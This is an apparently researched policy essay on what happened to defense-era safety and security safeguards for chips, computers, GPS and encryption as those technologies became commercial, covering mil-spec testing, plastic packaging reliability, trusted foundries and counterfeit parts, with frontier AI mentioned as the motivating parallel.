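# What happened to safety and security norms when defense-dependent technologies became commercial, and what it suggests for frontier AI

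## Four technologies that moved from defense to commercial markets

Semiconductors, digital computers, satellite navigation and encryption all depended on the US defense establishment in their early decades, and all four now serve mainly companies and private citizens. They reached the commercial market with safeguards, which here means rules, tests, design features and restrictions intended to make a technology safer, more secure or harder for an adversary to use. Some of these safeguards lasted after the customers changed, and others did not. What happened to them has practical importance again because of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which private companies mostly fund and governments have only recently begun to regulate.

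A sector counts as defense-dependent when military or intelligence agencies are its main funder, buyer, operator or holder of expertise. The best-documented cases are American, and other countries took different approaches. Mowery's *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* contrasts the US military, which bought chips from newcomers, with European defense ministries, which gave most of their money to established suppliers. The US military also wanted computer designs to circulate widely among companies and universities, unlike the British and Soviet militaries.

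### What the state did in each sector

A government's leverage over a technology's safeguards depends on its role. As a research funder, it can choose which problems people work on, but it can't make companies use the results in their products. As a buyer, it can require safeguards in the contract and reject products that lack them, as long as suppliers need its business. As an owner and operator, it can build safeguards into the system for every user without having to persuade anyone. As an evaluator, it tests and certifies other people's products, which matters only if customers care about the certificate. As a licensor, it decides who may legally sell or export a product, but it can't control foreign producers.

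In semiconductors, the government mattered most as a buyer. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, invented the transistor in 1947 without direct military funding. Its managers feared that the armed forces would classify the device, and partly to find out, they gave senior military researchers a private demonstration in 1948. The officers did not ask for it to be classified. Texas Instruments paid for most of the research behind its integrated circuit, a device with many transistors on a single chip, and Mowery compares the prospect of large military contracts to a prize that drew in the company's own money. Langlois, in *Computers and Semiconductors*, reports that almost all scholars agree that government purchases did more for the industry than government research money. Brock, in *An Existential Entrepreneur*, gives more credit to the military's spending on research and new manufacturing methods,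 but he too describes a customer that cared little about price, and such a customer can ask for tests that nobody else would pay for.

Computing depended on government funding from the beginning. The Army paid for ENIAC, the first fully electronic American digital computer, to calculate firing tables for artillery. Between 1949 and 1959, federal money covered 59 percent of computer research and development at seven large firms, including IBM and General Electric. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's sponsor of long-range research, set up a computing office in 1962. Within two years, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), it was giving computer science more support than all other federal agencies combined.

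The evaluator's role came later. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces it to the 1960s, when computers that many people could use at once created the problem of keeping users out of each other's files. In 1982 the Defense Department formally established a center to judge how well commercial systems did this, and the center's criteria became famous as the Orange Book. The center was part of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects classified American communications.

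GPS is the only one of the four technologies that the U.S. government owns outright. The Defense Department designed the satellite system and still largely funds and operates it, so a decision in Washington can change the signal for every receiver on earth.

Encryption differed from the previous cases because the state's hold on it came from knowledge. Until the 1970s, cryptography policy and information about cryptography belonged largely to the NSA, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). A small commercial market existed, but the most advanced techniques were secret. As that near-monopoly weakened, the government relied on its power to license exports. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that the law treated all encryption as a munition, so every sale abroad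 needed an individual license that named the product and the customer. The State Department granted the licenses on the NSA's advice. Nobody made a serious attempt to get Congress to regulate the use of encryption inside the United States, but export controls indirectly achieved much of the same effect. The NSA evaluated products here too, and by 1986 it had certified more than 400 encryption products.

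### When each sector became commercial

Of the four technologies, chips moved to commercial markets first and fastest. The government bought every integrated circuit shipped in 1962 but only a tenth of those shipped in 1978. By the 1970s, technology was also flowing from the commercial market to the military, and chips made for the armed forces often lagged behind commercial ones in performance.

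Computing depended on public research money for much longer than it depended on government buyers. By 1966 federal installations made up no more than 10 percent of the computers in the country, although the government still accounted for more than 40 percent of sales in the highest-performance class in 1972. The National Research Council puts the federal share of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering at roughly 70 percent from 1976 into the 1990s.

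The Defense Department lost influence over commercial software as its share of the market shrank. It once required the general-purpose computers it bought to support COBOL, a programming language for business, and COBOL spread commercially. In 1984 the department unveiled another language, Ada, for use in all defense applications. It hoped that commercial developers would adopt Ada too, but they largely ignored it.

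GPS moved only partly to commercial markets. Companies build the receivers and sell the services, but the military still controls the satellites. A Pentagon memo of April 1973 told the designers to consider civil needs, and The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* cites a 1974 project plan that provided an open signal for military and civil users. Popular accounts date civilian use to September 1983, when the White House offered GPS to civil aviation after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. Weeden (2025), a space-policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, found no directive that changed the program as a result, but he says the White House statement gave civil use political backing that officials invoked for years afterwards.

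GPS grew commercially over the following decade. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995) surveyed uses that ranged from air traffic control to the Internet. A 1996 presidential policy then had the Transportation Department chair a new board for the system jointly with the Defense Department.

The government lost its hold on encryption in two stages, first over the knowledge and later over exports. In 1977 it adopted the Data Encryption Standard, based on an IBM design, for its sensitive but unclassified data, and businesses began using it too. Around the same time, academic researchers developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without agreeing on a secret key beforehand. Officials began to loosen export licensing only in 1992. In January 2000 they stopped treating key length, the number of bits in a key,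 which determines how many keys an attacker must try, as a major test of whether a product could be exported.

### Kinds of safeguard and what can happen to them

A safety norm is an expectation that a product will not fail in ways that cause harm. Military chips were held to one through military specifications, or mil-specs, which are detailed government standards for anything the armed forces buy. Mil-spec chips could work in heat and vibration that would make ordinary chips fail.

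A security norm is an expectation that a product will resist deliberate attack, tampering or eavesdropping. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a 1967 conference talk on shared computers in which Bernard Peters of the NSA showed how security differs from safety. Several products on the market already stopped one user's program from overwriting another's memory, which is enough to prevent accidents, but they did not stop a program from reading another's memory. Peters argued that preventing this was just as important for classified material, because the programs on a shared machine "must be considered to be hostile."

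An access restriction limits who may have a technology, or how good a version they may have. Selective Availability, for example, was an error that the Defense Department added to the civilian GPS signal until May 2000 to make it less useful to an enemy, and it made GPS worse for every civilian. Such restrictions complicate any tally of losses, because lifting one may well leave the user better off, while any harm falls on the military, the intelligence agencies, or the people they protect. When a supplier drops a heat test, by contrast, the user has less protection.

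Once a technology goes commercial, four things can happen to a safeguard. It can survive, with the same requirement still applying to the same sort of product. Another mechanism can replace it and do the same job, regardless of who runs it, as when a company's own testing takes the place of a government inspector's. The safeguard can erode, with fewer and fewer products meeting it even though nobody decided to drop it. Or the government can deliberately withdraw it.

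A safeguard has been withdrawn, rather than eroded, if someone decided to remove it. An official who withdraws a safeguard has to give reasons and can change course if they prove wrong, whereas erosion may go unnoticed until something fails. A safeguard has been replaced only if the new mechanism does the old one's job. A supplier's promise to refund the price of a faulty chip is useful, but it doesn't replace a test that catches the fault before the chip goes into a missile.

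### Two cautions about the evidence

Some defense-era safeguards existed only on paper, so not every later departure from defense practice was a loss. From 1985 to 1987, according to a Justice Department statement in the Los Angeles Times (1996), the defense contractor Hughes ordered employees to skip certain environmental screening tests on circuits, pass circuits that had failed and falsify the records. A federal court convicted the company of criminal conspiracy in 1992 and fined it $3.5 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (1993) covers a similar case, in which Natel Engineering, a California supplier, admitted falsifying quality checks on circuits for military jets and missiles and agreed to pay $2.2 million. Two prosecutions cannot establish how common the practice was, but they show that a strict military specification did not guarantee that parts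 were tested.

Computing started with weaker security. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James Anderson reported to the US Air Force that "tiger teams", groups assigned to break into computer systems, had succeeded every time they tried. The panel believed no existing system could safely hold secrets that only some of its users were cleared to see. A task force had laid out much of the problem in 1970, but MacKenzie and Pottinger could find no immediate response to it. The Pentagon therefore had no set of secure machines for commercialization to destroy.

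Other safeguards worked roughly as intended but served somebody other than the user. Export limits on encryption helped American agencies keep reading foreign messages. Diffie and Landau argue that the limits also kept strong encryption away from Americans, since companies that earned half their revenue abroad did not want to build a separate, stronger version for the domestic market.

The commercial takeover of these sectors overlapped with the end of the Cold War, the global spread of manufacturing and faster technical change, so a safeguard that weakened after commercialization did not necessarily weaken because of it. In the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), a June memo, Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed services to increase their access to commercial technology. He gives two reasons in Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996): "we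 cannot afford the cost of a separate defense industrial sector," and the Pentagon was missing advances that commercial firms made every week. McNally (1998), an Air Force contracting officer, also cites both falling budgets and fast-moving electronics. Either pressure alone might have been enough to push the military toward commercial technology.

The loosening of encryption controls has more possible causes. Diffie and Landau name the Internet, which created a demand for secure communication that the government could not ignore, and open-source software, which volunteers in many countries could write and share beyond any one government's control. The American share of the world economy had also fallen from a little more than half in the late 1940s, which made it easier for customers to buy elsewhere. In 2000 European governments dropped most of their own controls, and Washington followed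 within weeks. The Pentagon also wanted looser rules because it hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial products and needed good encryption in them.

Mil-spec chips already trailed commercial ones in the 1970s, so the budget cuts of the 1990s cannot have caused that gap, though they probably made it harder to tolerate. MacKenzie and Pottinger make a similar argument about secure computers. They write that the end of the Cold War did send the Pentagon looking for cheaper commercial products, but that the market for highly secure systems was already in trouble by the 1980s, when the machines cost too much and came out too late for many of the buyers who had asked for them.

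## Military purchasing and the reliability of chips

Before the transistor, military electronics ran on vacuum tubes, which were bulky, fragile and unreliable. A 1952 study found that tube problems kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in the chip industry, gives this as one reason the armed forces paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did in the middle and late 1950s. They wanted light, low-power parts that rarely failed and could work in heat and radiation.

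Those demands changed what the industry made for everyone. The first transistors used germanium, which could not cover the temperature range the military wanted. Silicon was harder to purify but covered that range. Texas Instruments brought out the first silicon transistor in 1954 and had no competitor for three years. Silicon also turned out to suit integrated circuits better, and in 1966 production of silicon devices overtook that of germanium ones, so civilian buyers got the wider temperature range too.

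Reliability was also the argument for the integrated circuit. By 1960 a single transistor seldom failed, but a large system contained so many parts that something in it often did, and many failures happened at the connections between parts. Integrated circuits seemed likely to solve both problems. Private buyers had doubts, and IBM, the largest private customer of every major chip maker, decided against using them in its System/360 computers. But in 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for the Apollo moon missions would use integrated circuits, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile.

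Slomovic, drawing on the economist Richard Levin, explains that these orders repaid suppliers' cost of entering the field through high prices on the first units. Large volumes then brought costs down, because chip makers improve with practice. For one kind of memory chip in the 1970s, the price per bit fell 32 percent each time total output doubled. The military also gave suppliers extensive feedback on their products, and it wanted a second supplier for each chip, so know-how passed between competitors.

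### How a chip qualified for military use

In *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?*, McNally (1997) traces military specifications to equipment failures in war. In one of his examples, a German panzer division could move only 42 of the 104 tanks it was taking to Stalingrad in 1942 because mice had eaten the insulation.

*Government-Imposed Barriers to the Use of Commercial Integrated Circuits in Military Systems* (Gentsch, Peterson and Webster, 1996), a study for the Pentagon, describes a general standard that required chips to have a hermetic package, an airtight case of glass, metal or ceramic that keeps moisture away from the chip's aluminum wiring. A contractor who wanted a chip in molded plastic had to ask for a waiver.

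The maker then had to qualify each type of part. The tests, from a manual called MIL-STD-883, covered electrical, thermal, mechanical and chemical stress. A military chip had to work from −55 °C to +125 °C, whereas consumer chips usually need to work only from 0 °C to 70 °C. It also had to survive 50 cycles between −65 °C and +150 °C, which strain the chip and its package because their materials expand at different rates. In burn-in, the maker runs chips hot and under power for days so that those with hidden flaws fail at the factory. *Qualification pathways for Photonic Integrated Circuits in Astrophotonic Space Missions* (2026), a plan for testing optical chips for space astronomy, still uses the MIL-STD-883 burn-in, which lasts 168 hours at 125 °C.

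Makers also had to test samples from each lot, a batch of chips made together. Biddle, a quality engineer in the Texas Instruments division that sells military chips, explains in *Commercial Plastic Microcircuits* that military customers received inspection data with each lot and that the maker kept the records for five years. Commercial customers don't get the data, and a single commercial lot code can cover more than 100,000 chips. The data gave the buyer assurance, meaning evidence that a protection works as claimed, but a chip sold without that evidence can be just as reliable.

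Biddle, who is no critic of military parts, says the system put every chip through the same checks despite years of data showing that some checks were unnecessary. In 1989 the Pentagon began replacing its list of qualified parts with a list of qualified manufacturers. Its inspectors now audited a factory's whole process, and a maker with enough data could change or drop individual tests. The old list had also required production in the United States. The new one let makers package chips abroad, and later make them there, so the Pentagon also had to decide which suppliers to trust.

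### Why share matters more than spending

The Pentagon's power to impose tests like these faded as the government's share of the market shrank. Government purchases of integrated circuits rose every year from 1962 to 1968, but the total market grew much faster. Slomovic reprints these figures from the economist John Tilton, who estimated the government purchases for 1962 and 1964. The column for other buyers is the total market minus government purchases.

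| Year | All integrated circuits shipped ($ million) | Bought by the US government ($ million) | Bought by others ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

In 1962 a chip maker that refused a military test had nobody else to sell to, but in 1968 it could still compete for $197 million of business from customers who had never asked for the test. Government purchases grew almost 29-fold over those years, so a Pentagon official who looked only at the budget would have expected the military to have more influence over chip makers.

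Testing takes engineers, equipment and factory time. While the military was the only customer, a company had no better use for them and could recover the cost in its prices. As the commercial market grew, the company could earn more by putting the same engineers on commercial work, so the military had to pay more to get its orders accepted. The military's share of the market also determines whether its requirements affect chips it doesn't buy. A sole customer's tests apply to everything the factory makes, whereas a customer with a tenth of the market can pay for a separate batch but doesn't change the ordinary product.

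By Levin's figures, the military and aerospace share of American semiconductor sales fell from 50 percent in 1960 to 36 percent in 1965 and 10 percent in 1979. These figures leave out the chips that companies such as IBM made for themselves, so the true military share was lower still. Gentsch and colleagues find a fall from 23 percent in 1985 to 8 percent in 1994. Their method differs from Levin's and includes chips inside other equipment the Pentagon bought, so the two series can't be joined.

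The Pentagon also spread its small share of purchases across many types of chip. Gentsch and colleagues report that commercial industries such as carmaking and telecommunications generally used fewer than 300 types, while the Pentagon used more than 12,000. It often wanted suppliers to keep making a chip for the life of a weapon, which could be 20 years or more.

The amount the military spent still affected whether anyone would supply its parts at all. Hanlon (1996), in *The Future of Components for High Reliability Military and Space Applications*, surveyed the field for Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons. When he asked an engineering manager at Texas Instruments about the idea that industry would have to keep making such parts, the manager replied, "Why?" The company would drop its military products "in a heartbeat" if they became unprofitable. The military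 market was then worth $1.4 billion a year, nearly five times what the government had spent on all semiconductors in 1968, without adjusting for inflation. That was enough to keep Texas Instruments selling military chips, but it gave the Pentagon little say over the chips the company made for other customers.

### The VHSIC program

By the late 1970s defense contractors were struggling to get advanced chips for weapons, and the Defense Department had lost much of its power as a buyer. In 1979 the department started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) program to regain influence by funding research. The program's cost grew from a planned $200 million to nearly $1 billion by 1988. Its first phase aimed for a fivefold improvement over the best laboratory chips of the time, and Slomovic reports that it met that goal.

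The money came with access restrictions because the department feared that the Soviet Union would copy the chips. Officials could classify the technology, two sets of export rules limited sales abroad, and the contracts restricted what companies could publish. These rules covered manufacturing methods as well as finished chips, so a company with a large commercial business risked developing a better process that it couldn't use in its ordinary factories. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, both large commercial chip makers, cited the possible restrictions as a reason for not joining the program. By 1988 Intel was preparing to release the 80486, a commercial processor with more than a million transistors that it had developed outside the program.

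The companies that did join, including IBM and Texas Instruments, had put about $300 million of their own money into the work and wanted to sell the results commercially. They drafted their own proposal for what the rules should allow. Military use was also slow, because the chips were expensive and weapons managers were reluctant to risk something untried. When Slomovic wrote, with the program still running, only one aircraft, the F-111D, was getting new circuit cards with VHSIC chips. She expected the technology to spread into commercial products whatever the department did.

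### The Perry memorandum

In June 1994, fifteen years after VHSIC began, Defense Secretary Perry issued a memo requiring programs to specify the performance they needed from a new system and let the supplier decide how to achieve it. If that was impractical, they had to use a non-government standard. Mil-specs became a "last resort" that required a waiver. Programs could still reorder items already in the inventory without a waiver, and the Navy's director of nuclear propulsion kept control over the specifications for its reactors.

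He also ordered the services to reduce direct government oversight by relying on process controls and non-government standards instead of testing and inspection during development and production. Process control means that a manufacturer monitors and adjusts each step of production so that it makes fewer bad parts.

Gentsch and colleagues thought the services went further than Perry had asked. The Army in particular began by banning almost all mil-specs from its contracts, regardless of their purpose or how critical the system was. McNally, who relied partly on their study, called the implementation "overzealous". Gentsch and colleagues worried that when the services dropped a document, they would also drop the work it required, such as tracking design changes. They also noted that the government had until then assumed liability for products developed under mil-specs, and that contractors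 now had to bear it.

Military chips fared better than this suggests. The qualified manufacturers list already relied on process audits, and in 1995 the Pentagon reissued the list's rules as a performance specification, which made them acceptable under Perry's policy. The new version no longer automatically required parts to work from −55 °C to +125 °C and let makers qualify a part for any stated temperature range. Biddle also points out that Perry never ordered anyone to use commercial chips. The government withdrew its general preference for mil-spec parts but kept a military qualification system for those who still wanted one.

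### Plastic packages against hermetic ones

Whether this made equipment less reliable depended largely on how well plastic packages held up, since most commercial chips came in them. Moisture can get through molded plastic and, in the presence of chloride or similar contaminants, corrode the chip's wiring. Plastic parts had gained a reputation for such corrosion in the 1970s.

Schultz and Gottesfeld (1994), in *Reliability Considerations for Using Plastic-Encapsulated Microcircuits in Military Applications*, argued that cleaner materials had largely solved the problem. Their employer, Harris Semiconductor, sold chips in both ceramic and plastic packages, and they compared many of the same chip types in each, using test results from January 1987 to July 1994. Harris ran the life test at 125 °C or more, and they used the results to calculate the failure rate expected at 55 °C. The rate was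 7.9 failures per billion hours of operation (FIT) for about 118,000 ceramic parts, 8.2 for about 342,000 parts in the standard plastic package, and 1.0 for about 27,000 parts in a smaller plastic package.

Harris also put chips through 1,000 temperature cycles between −65 °C and +150 °C. The failure rates were 380 per million for ceramic and 440 per million for standard plastic. Those rates represent about four failed ceramic chips and twelve failed plastic ones, too few to show that either package was better. None of the 12,234 chips in the smaller plastic package failed. In a humidity test of 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85 percent relative humidity, about 900 per million standard plastic parts failed, but only about 100 per million failed from corrosion. All of these were small, fairly simple chips, so the results are weak evidence of how a large processor would perform.

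Hanlon collected evidence from customers, who have less reason to overstate the reliability of a chip maker's products. The most useful evidence came from Honeywell, which used chips in both plastic and ceramic packages in the same kinds of airliner electronics. The equipment flew about ten hours a day, and Honeywell did all the repairs under a five-year warranty, so it had complete records. Digital chips, processors and memory in plastic failed half as often as the same parts in ceramic. Analog parts in plastic at first seemed to fail three times as often as ceramic ones, but one part from one manufacturer accounted for half of the failures, and Honeywell had been using it outside its rated temperature range.

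John Fink of Honeywell attributed the good results to commercial production lines, which ran at much higher volume than military ones and improved all the time, while a manufacturer needed government permission to change an approved military line. Honeywell even found that unscreened plastic parts did better in service than screened ones, and it blamed outside test houses for damaging chips. But Honeywell had chosen its suppliers carefully and had agreements with them to report every change, so a buyer who simply ordered from a catalog couldn't count on the same results.

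Rockwell's handheld military GPS receiver provided a weaker test. Its plastic parts ran for 254 million component-hours with at most 46 failures, roughly the rate a military handbook predicted for mil-spec parts. But nobody ran matching receivers with ceramic chips, and Gentsch and colleagues also describe critics who thought the handbook's formulas were biased in favor of ceramic.

Biddle, whose division made its money from military parts, replied that published failure rates make commercial chips look better than they are, because commercial makers test many more of them. The standard calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate at 60 percent confidence. With no failures, that limit is about 916 FIT after a million device-hours of testing and about 9 after 100 million, even if the chips are identical. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between makers' published figures,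 but a weaker objection to Honeywell's data, which came from repairs in service.

He also showed how much suppliers differed. In a Texas Instruments study of logic chips from six companies, between 0.04 percent and 27 percent failed in temperature cycling, depending on the supplier, and life-test failure rates ran from 0.1 to 66 FIT. So a buyer can learn little about the chips in a particular shipment from an average for "plastic", and commercial buyers don't get the lot data that would help.

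Extreme temperatures were an easier problem to handle. When an Air Force laboratory tested 686 plastic parts across the full military temperature range, 13 failed to meet their electrical limits. Buyers could find such parts by testing, but not always cheaply. In Biddle's worst-case model, a simple commercial chip cost $0.25, or $3.83 after full extra testing, while a ceramic chip that was already qualified cost $1.50. The extra testing could also damage chips and void the maker's warranty.

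The evidence on how well plastic parts survive storage was mixed. A missile may sit for years without power and then has to work the first time, and the Army's missile engineers worried that moisture would get into the parts while it sat. University of Maryland researchers examined chips that had spent 12 years in a distributor's warehouse and estimated an average life of more than 20 years. But in a Navy storage study for the F/A-18 fighter, 17 of 53 plastic devices no longer met their electrical specifications at room temperature. Both studies were small and their storage conditions differed, so neither could establish whether plastic parts would last in a missile kept in a damp bunker.

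Radiation was a separate problem, because a chip that survives heat and humidity can still fail in space or near a nuclear explosion. Hanlon, who favored commercial parts, admitted that their makers did not deliberately harden them against radiation and that there was no single solution.

### Requirements that commercial customers also wanted

Some of the military's requirements survived because other industries needed reliable chips too. Car engines expose chips to heat and vibration, and carmakers pay for repairs under warranty. In 1994 Chrysler, Ford and General Motors' electronics subsidiary Delco issued shared standards for auditing chip suppliers and stress-testing their products. Gentsch and colleagues considered these standards analogous to the military's, and the toughest of the three temperature grades came close to the military range. Boeing bought its chips through outside test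 laboratories, which could use only suppliers Boeing had approved.

According to JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, its committees worked in the 1990s to convert military requirements into commercial standards, and carmakers began to attend the meetings. The commercial tests were harder in some respects. Harris put its plastic automotive parts through 1,000 temperature cycles to qualify them, while the military required hermetic chips to withstand 50.

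Requirements with little commercial demand did worse. Few civilian buyers need a chip that resists heavy radiation, works after decades in storage or stays on sale for 20 years. Biddle put the product life of commercial chips at 1 to 5 years, compared with 10 to more than 20 years for military ones.

### How military and space buyers choose parts now

Hanlon predicted that ceramic military chips and radiation-hardened chips would disappear before the end of the century. They didn't, but they stopped being the automatic choice. Hodson, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on the Use of Commercial-Off-The-Shelf ... Parts for NASA Missions*, explain that NASA traditionally used certain classes of mil-spec parts without further testing and required screening and lot tests for everything else. They conclude that the best commercial manufacturers now make parts at least as reliable as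 mil-spec ones, if engineers keep within datasheet limits. Their guidance separates leading manufacturers with established products from the rest of the market, and it sets different checks for cheap robotic missions and for missions that carry astronauts. They also cover military practice, such as the Army aviation and missile center's own sequence of qualification tests for plastic-packaged devices.

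NASA (2023) reported that commercial parts were becoming more common in its lower-cost robotic missions. At the same time, NASA engineers were working with industry on a standard military class of plastic chips, so that space projects could buy plastic parts without retesting ordinary commercial ones. In a draft standard, NASA (2025) planned to set separate requirements for automotive-qualified parts and other commercial parts.

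Designers now mix all of these sources in one device. *Environmental qualification and performance of a CubeSat-scale dual optical frequency comb payload* (2026) describes an instrument for a small satellite in low orbit. Its engineers chose capacitors and other passive parts that met the automotive standard, and military-grade transistors and diodes for the version that will fly. To save money, they did not use radiation-hardened electronics, relying instead on error-correcting memory, a power supply divided into sections so that one fault can't spread, and monitoring that shuts the system down if the current or voltage is abnormal.

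## Accredited factories and the origin of chips

A chip can pass every test in the military manual and still be unsafe to put in a weapon. Heat cycles and burn-in expose weak materials and poor workmanship, but they can't establish who made the part or whether somebody changed the design. A saboteur could add a circuit that stays idle until it receives a particular signal, and a tester who didn't know the signal would never trigger it. A counterfeiter can sand the markings off a used chip and print new ones, and that chip may work perfectly on a test bench but fail a year later in an aircraft.

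These worries grew as chip makers moved packaging and then fabrication out of the United States. *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (Glum, 2024) sorts them into integrity, accessibility and confidentiality. A chip has integrity if nobody has tampered with it, and it is accessible if the military can keep buying it. Confidentiality means that an adversary can't learn how to defeat a weapon by studying its chips.

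The government at first relied on its own plant for some of its most sensitive chips. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) describes an NSA laboratory, launched in 1990, that National Semiconductor ran for the agency. In 2003 Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The Pentagon and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry program in 2004.

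### How the Pentagon vets a chip maker

A foundry is a factory that makes chips from other companies' designs. Under the 2004 program, the Pentagon vets the people and processes behind a chip instead of searching the finished product for sabotage. GAO, Congress's audit agency, testified in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015) that the assessment covers design, manufacturing and distribution, and that an accredited supplier needs security clearances for its facilities and staff. Chesebrough (2023), in a briefing to a defense conference, adds that the program provides a chain of custody, so the buyer knows who has handled a part.

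The reasoning behind accreditation is that anyone who wants to alter a chip during production needs access to the design files, the production line or the finished parts, and controlling that access is easier than finding a few malicious transistors among millions of legitimate ones. But the protection covers only the steps that accredited suppliers carry out, so a chip from a vetted factory can still contain a flaw that somebody added to the design earlier.

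By 2007 the Pentagon had extended the program beyond foundries to companies that design, assemble, test and package chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredited them. The Department of Defense (2012) gave accreditation its force by requiring its buyers to use accredited suppliers for chips custom-made or tailored for a specific military use. The rule did not cover ordinary catalog chips.

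Accreditation allowed a company to bid for work that required it but did not guarantee any orders. According to the National Academies' *Summary from the Workshop Proceedings*, participants at a 2016 Air Force workshop asked a DMEA speaker why a supplier would not want to be accredited. The answers included the cost, the poor return on investment and the fear of failing the screening. Still, 64 suppliers had accreditation by August 2014.

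### One leading-edge supplier

Only one of those 64 companies, IBM, offered leading-edge technology that met the Pentagon's needs. IBM had held the program's main contract since 2004. In October 2014 it announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company whose main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates government. The federal committee that reviews foreign investments approved the deal, which closed in July 2015. The Pentagon then moved IBM's contract to the American arm of GlobalFoundries, with an option to renew each year until 2023.

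The program lost its supply of the most advanced chips because of an ordinary business decision, though the obvious worry had been the foreign owner. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing chips below 12 nanometers. The figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser chips that use less power. Blessing reports that the program could no longer guarantee access to the most advanced chips after that. The clearances and accreditations remained in place and still protected older kinds of chip, but no accredited factory could make the newest ones.

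The arrangement has lasted for those older generations. In September 2023 the Pentagon gave GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract for chips at 12 nanometers and larger. Munoz, in *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*, puts its value at $3.1 billion, with $17.3 million up front, so $3.1 billion is probably a ceiling on orders. Military programs can choose how much security to pay for. A GlobalFoundries executive quoted by Defense and Munitions listed the options as the company's own protections, special handling for export-controlled designs, and Category 1A, the highest level of accreditation.

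The two accredited GlobalFoundries plants are in Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. In October 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to shift up to $955 million of an existing subsidy toward them in return for a larger investment by the company (Semiconductor Today, *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment*). The United Arab Emirates still backed GlobalFoundries in July 2026 (The National, *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries wins $300 million US award to develop faster chips*, 2026). That summer the quantum computing company IonQ bought SkyWater, another Category 1A foundry. IonQ will get dedicated production lines, and SkyWater will continue to serve outside customers (Quantum Computing Report, 2026).

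### Counterfeit parts

Counterfeiting mostly involved the catalog chips that accreditation did not cover. Military equipment stays in use after its chips go out of production, so buyers often have to rely on independent distributors and brokers, who may not know where their stock came from.

In a report published in May 2012, Senate Armed Services Committee staff identified about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts in the defense supply chain in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. They followed more than 100 of the cases back through the sellers and traced over 70 percent of the suspect parts to China. Counterfeiters there often stripped old chips from discarded electronics and re-marked them as new. Suspect parts had reached equipment for the SH-60B helicopter and the C-130J transport plane. Companies had not reported most of the cases to the Pentagon or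 to criminal investigators.

Before the final report came out, Congress passed Section 818 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2012, which made contractors responsible for keeping counterfeits out. The Pentagon set its own policy in 2013 and in 2014 added contract rules on detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronics. Blessing lists the later steps. Since 2016 contractors have been able to recover the cost of dealing with counterfeits if they have a Pentagon-approved detection system and report what they find. A law passed that year required customs officers to share information about suspected counterfeits, along with samples. In 2019 the government's general purchasing rules required contractors and subcontractors to report suspect parts to a database shared by government and industry.

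These rules correct the reporting failures that the Senate staff had found, and they give contractors a financial reason to check what they buy. It is harder to say whether they have reduced counterfeiting, because better reporting would raise the number of known cases even if the number of fakes fell. The rules also do little to reduce the need to buy from brokers.

### Evidence about the chip itself

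With no accredited source for the newest chips, the Pentagon needed a way to justify using chips from other factories. In June 2025 it issued Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (Department of Defense, 2025). The instruction defines trusted microelectronics as parts that work as intended and have no exploitable vulnerabilities, whether intentional or accidental. The definition does not depend on who owns the factory.

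Each military service and defense agency can meet its needs in one or more of three ways. It can buy from an accredited supplier, which remains the rule for custom chips when such a supplier is available. It can use "evidence-based assurance", a reasoned case, supported by data, that the risks are under control. Or its head can approve another method based on a risk assessment.

The evidence can include test results, the chip's security features, precautions against counterfeits, and how the program manages design blocks from other companies. Using an accredited supplier also counts. The instruction doesn't define how much evidence is enough and leaves the criteria to DMEA.

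More detailed advice followed on August 25, 2026, when the NSA released two reports on threats to custom chips. One sorts the ways an adversary could interfere into 18 categories, including design software, design requirements and third-party design blocks. The other recommends protections for the lowest of three levels of assurance. Rambus (2026), a company that sells security technology for chips, explains that this level applies when a failure would reduce a government capability but leave the essential ones working. Programs should carry out additional validation unless accredited suppliers handle all development and manufacturing. According to Jamison (2026), in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*, this is the first of three planned assurance reports. The NSA reserves the highest level for systems whose failure could cause "exceptionally grave harm", and these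 systems did not yet have equivalent guidance.

Unlike accreditation, the new approach can be applied to a chip from a commercial factory that would never seek clearances for its staff. But it depends on finding problems, and tests tend to miss hidden circuits. The NSA's guidance therefore covers the whole development process, though it mostly leaves out confidentiality and packages that combine several chips.

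Enforcement may be a bigger weakness. Blessing writes that the Pentagon has often waived the requirement to use trusted suppliers when contractors cited cost or schedule. A February 2024 update required the head of a service or agency to approve purchases from unaccredited suppliers, but those officials can still waive requirements under the 2025 instruction.

### Secure Enclave

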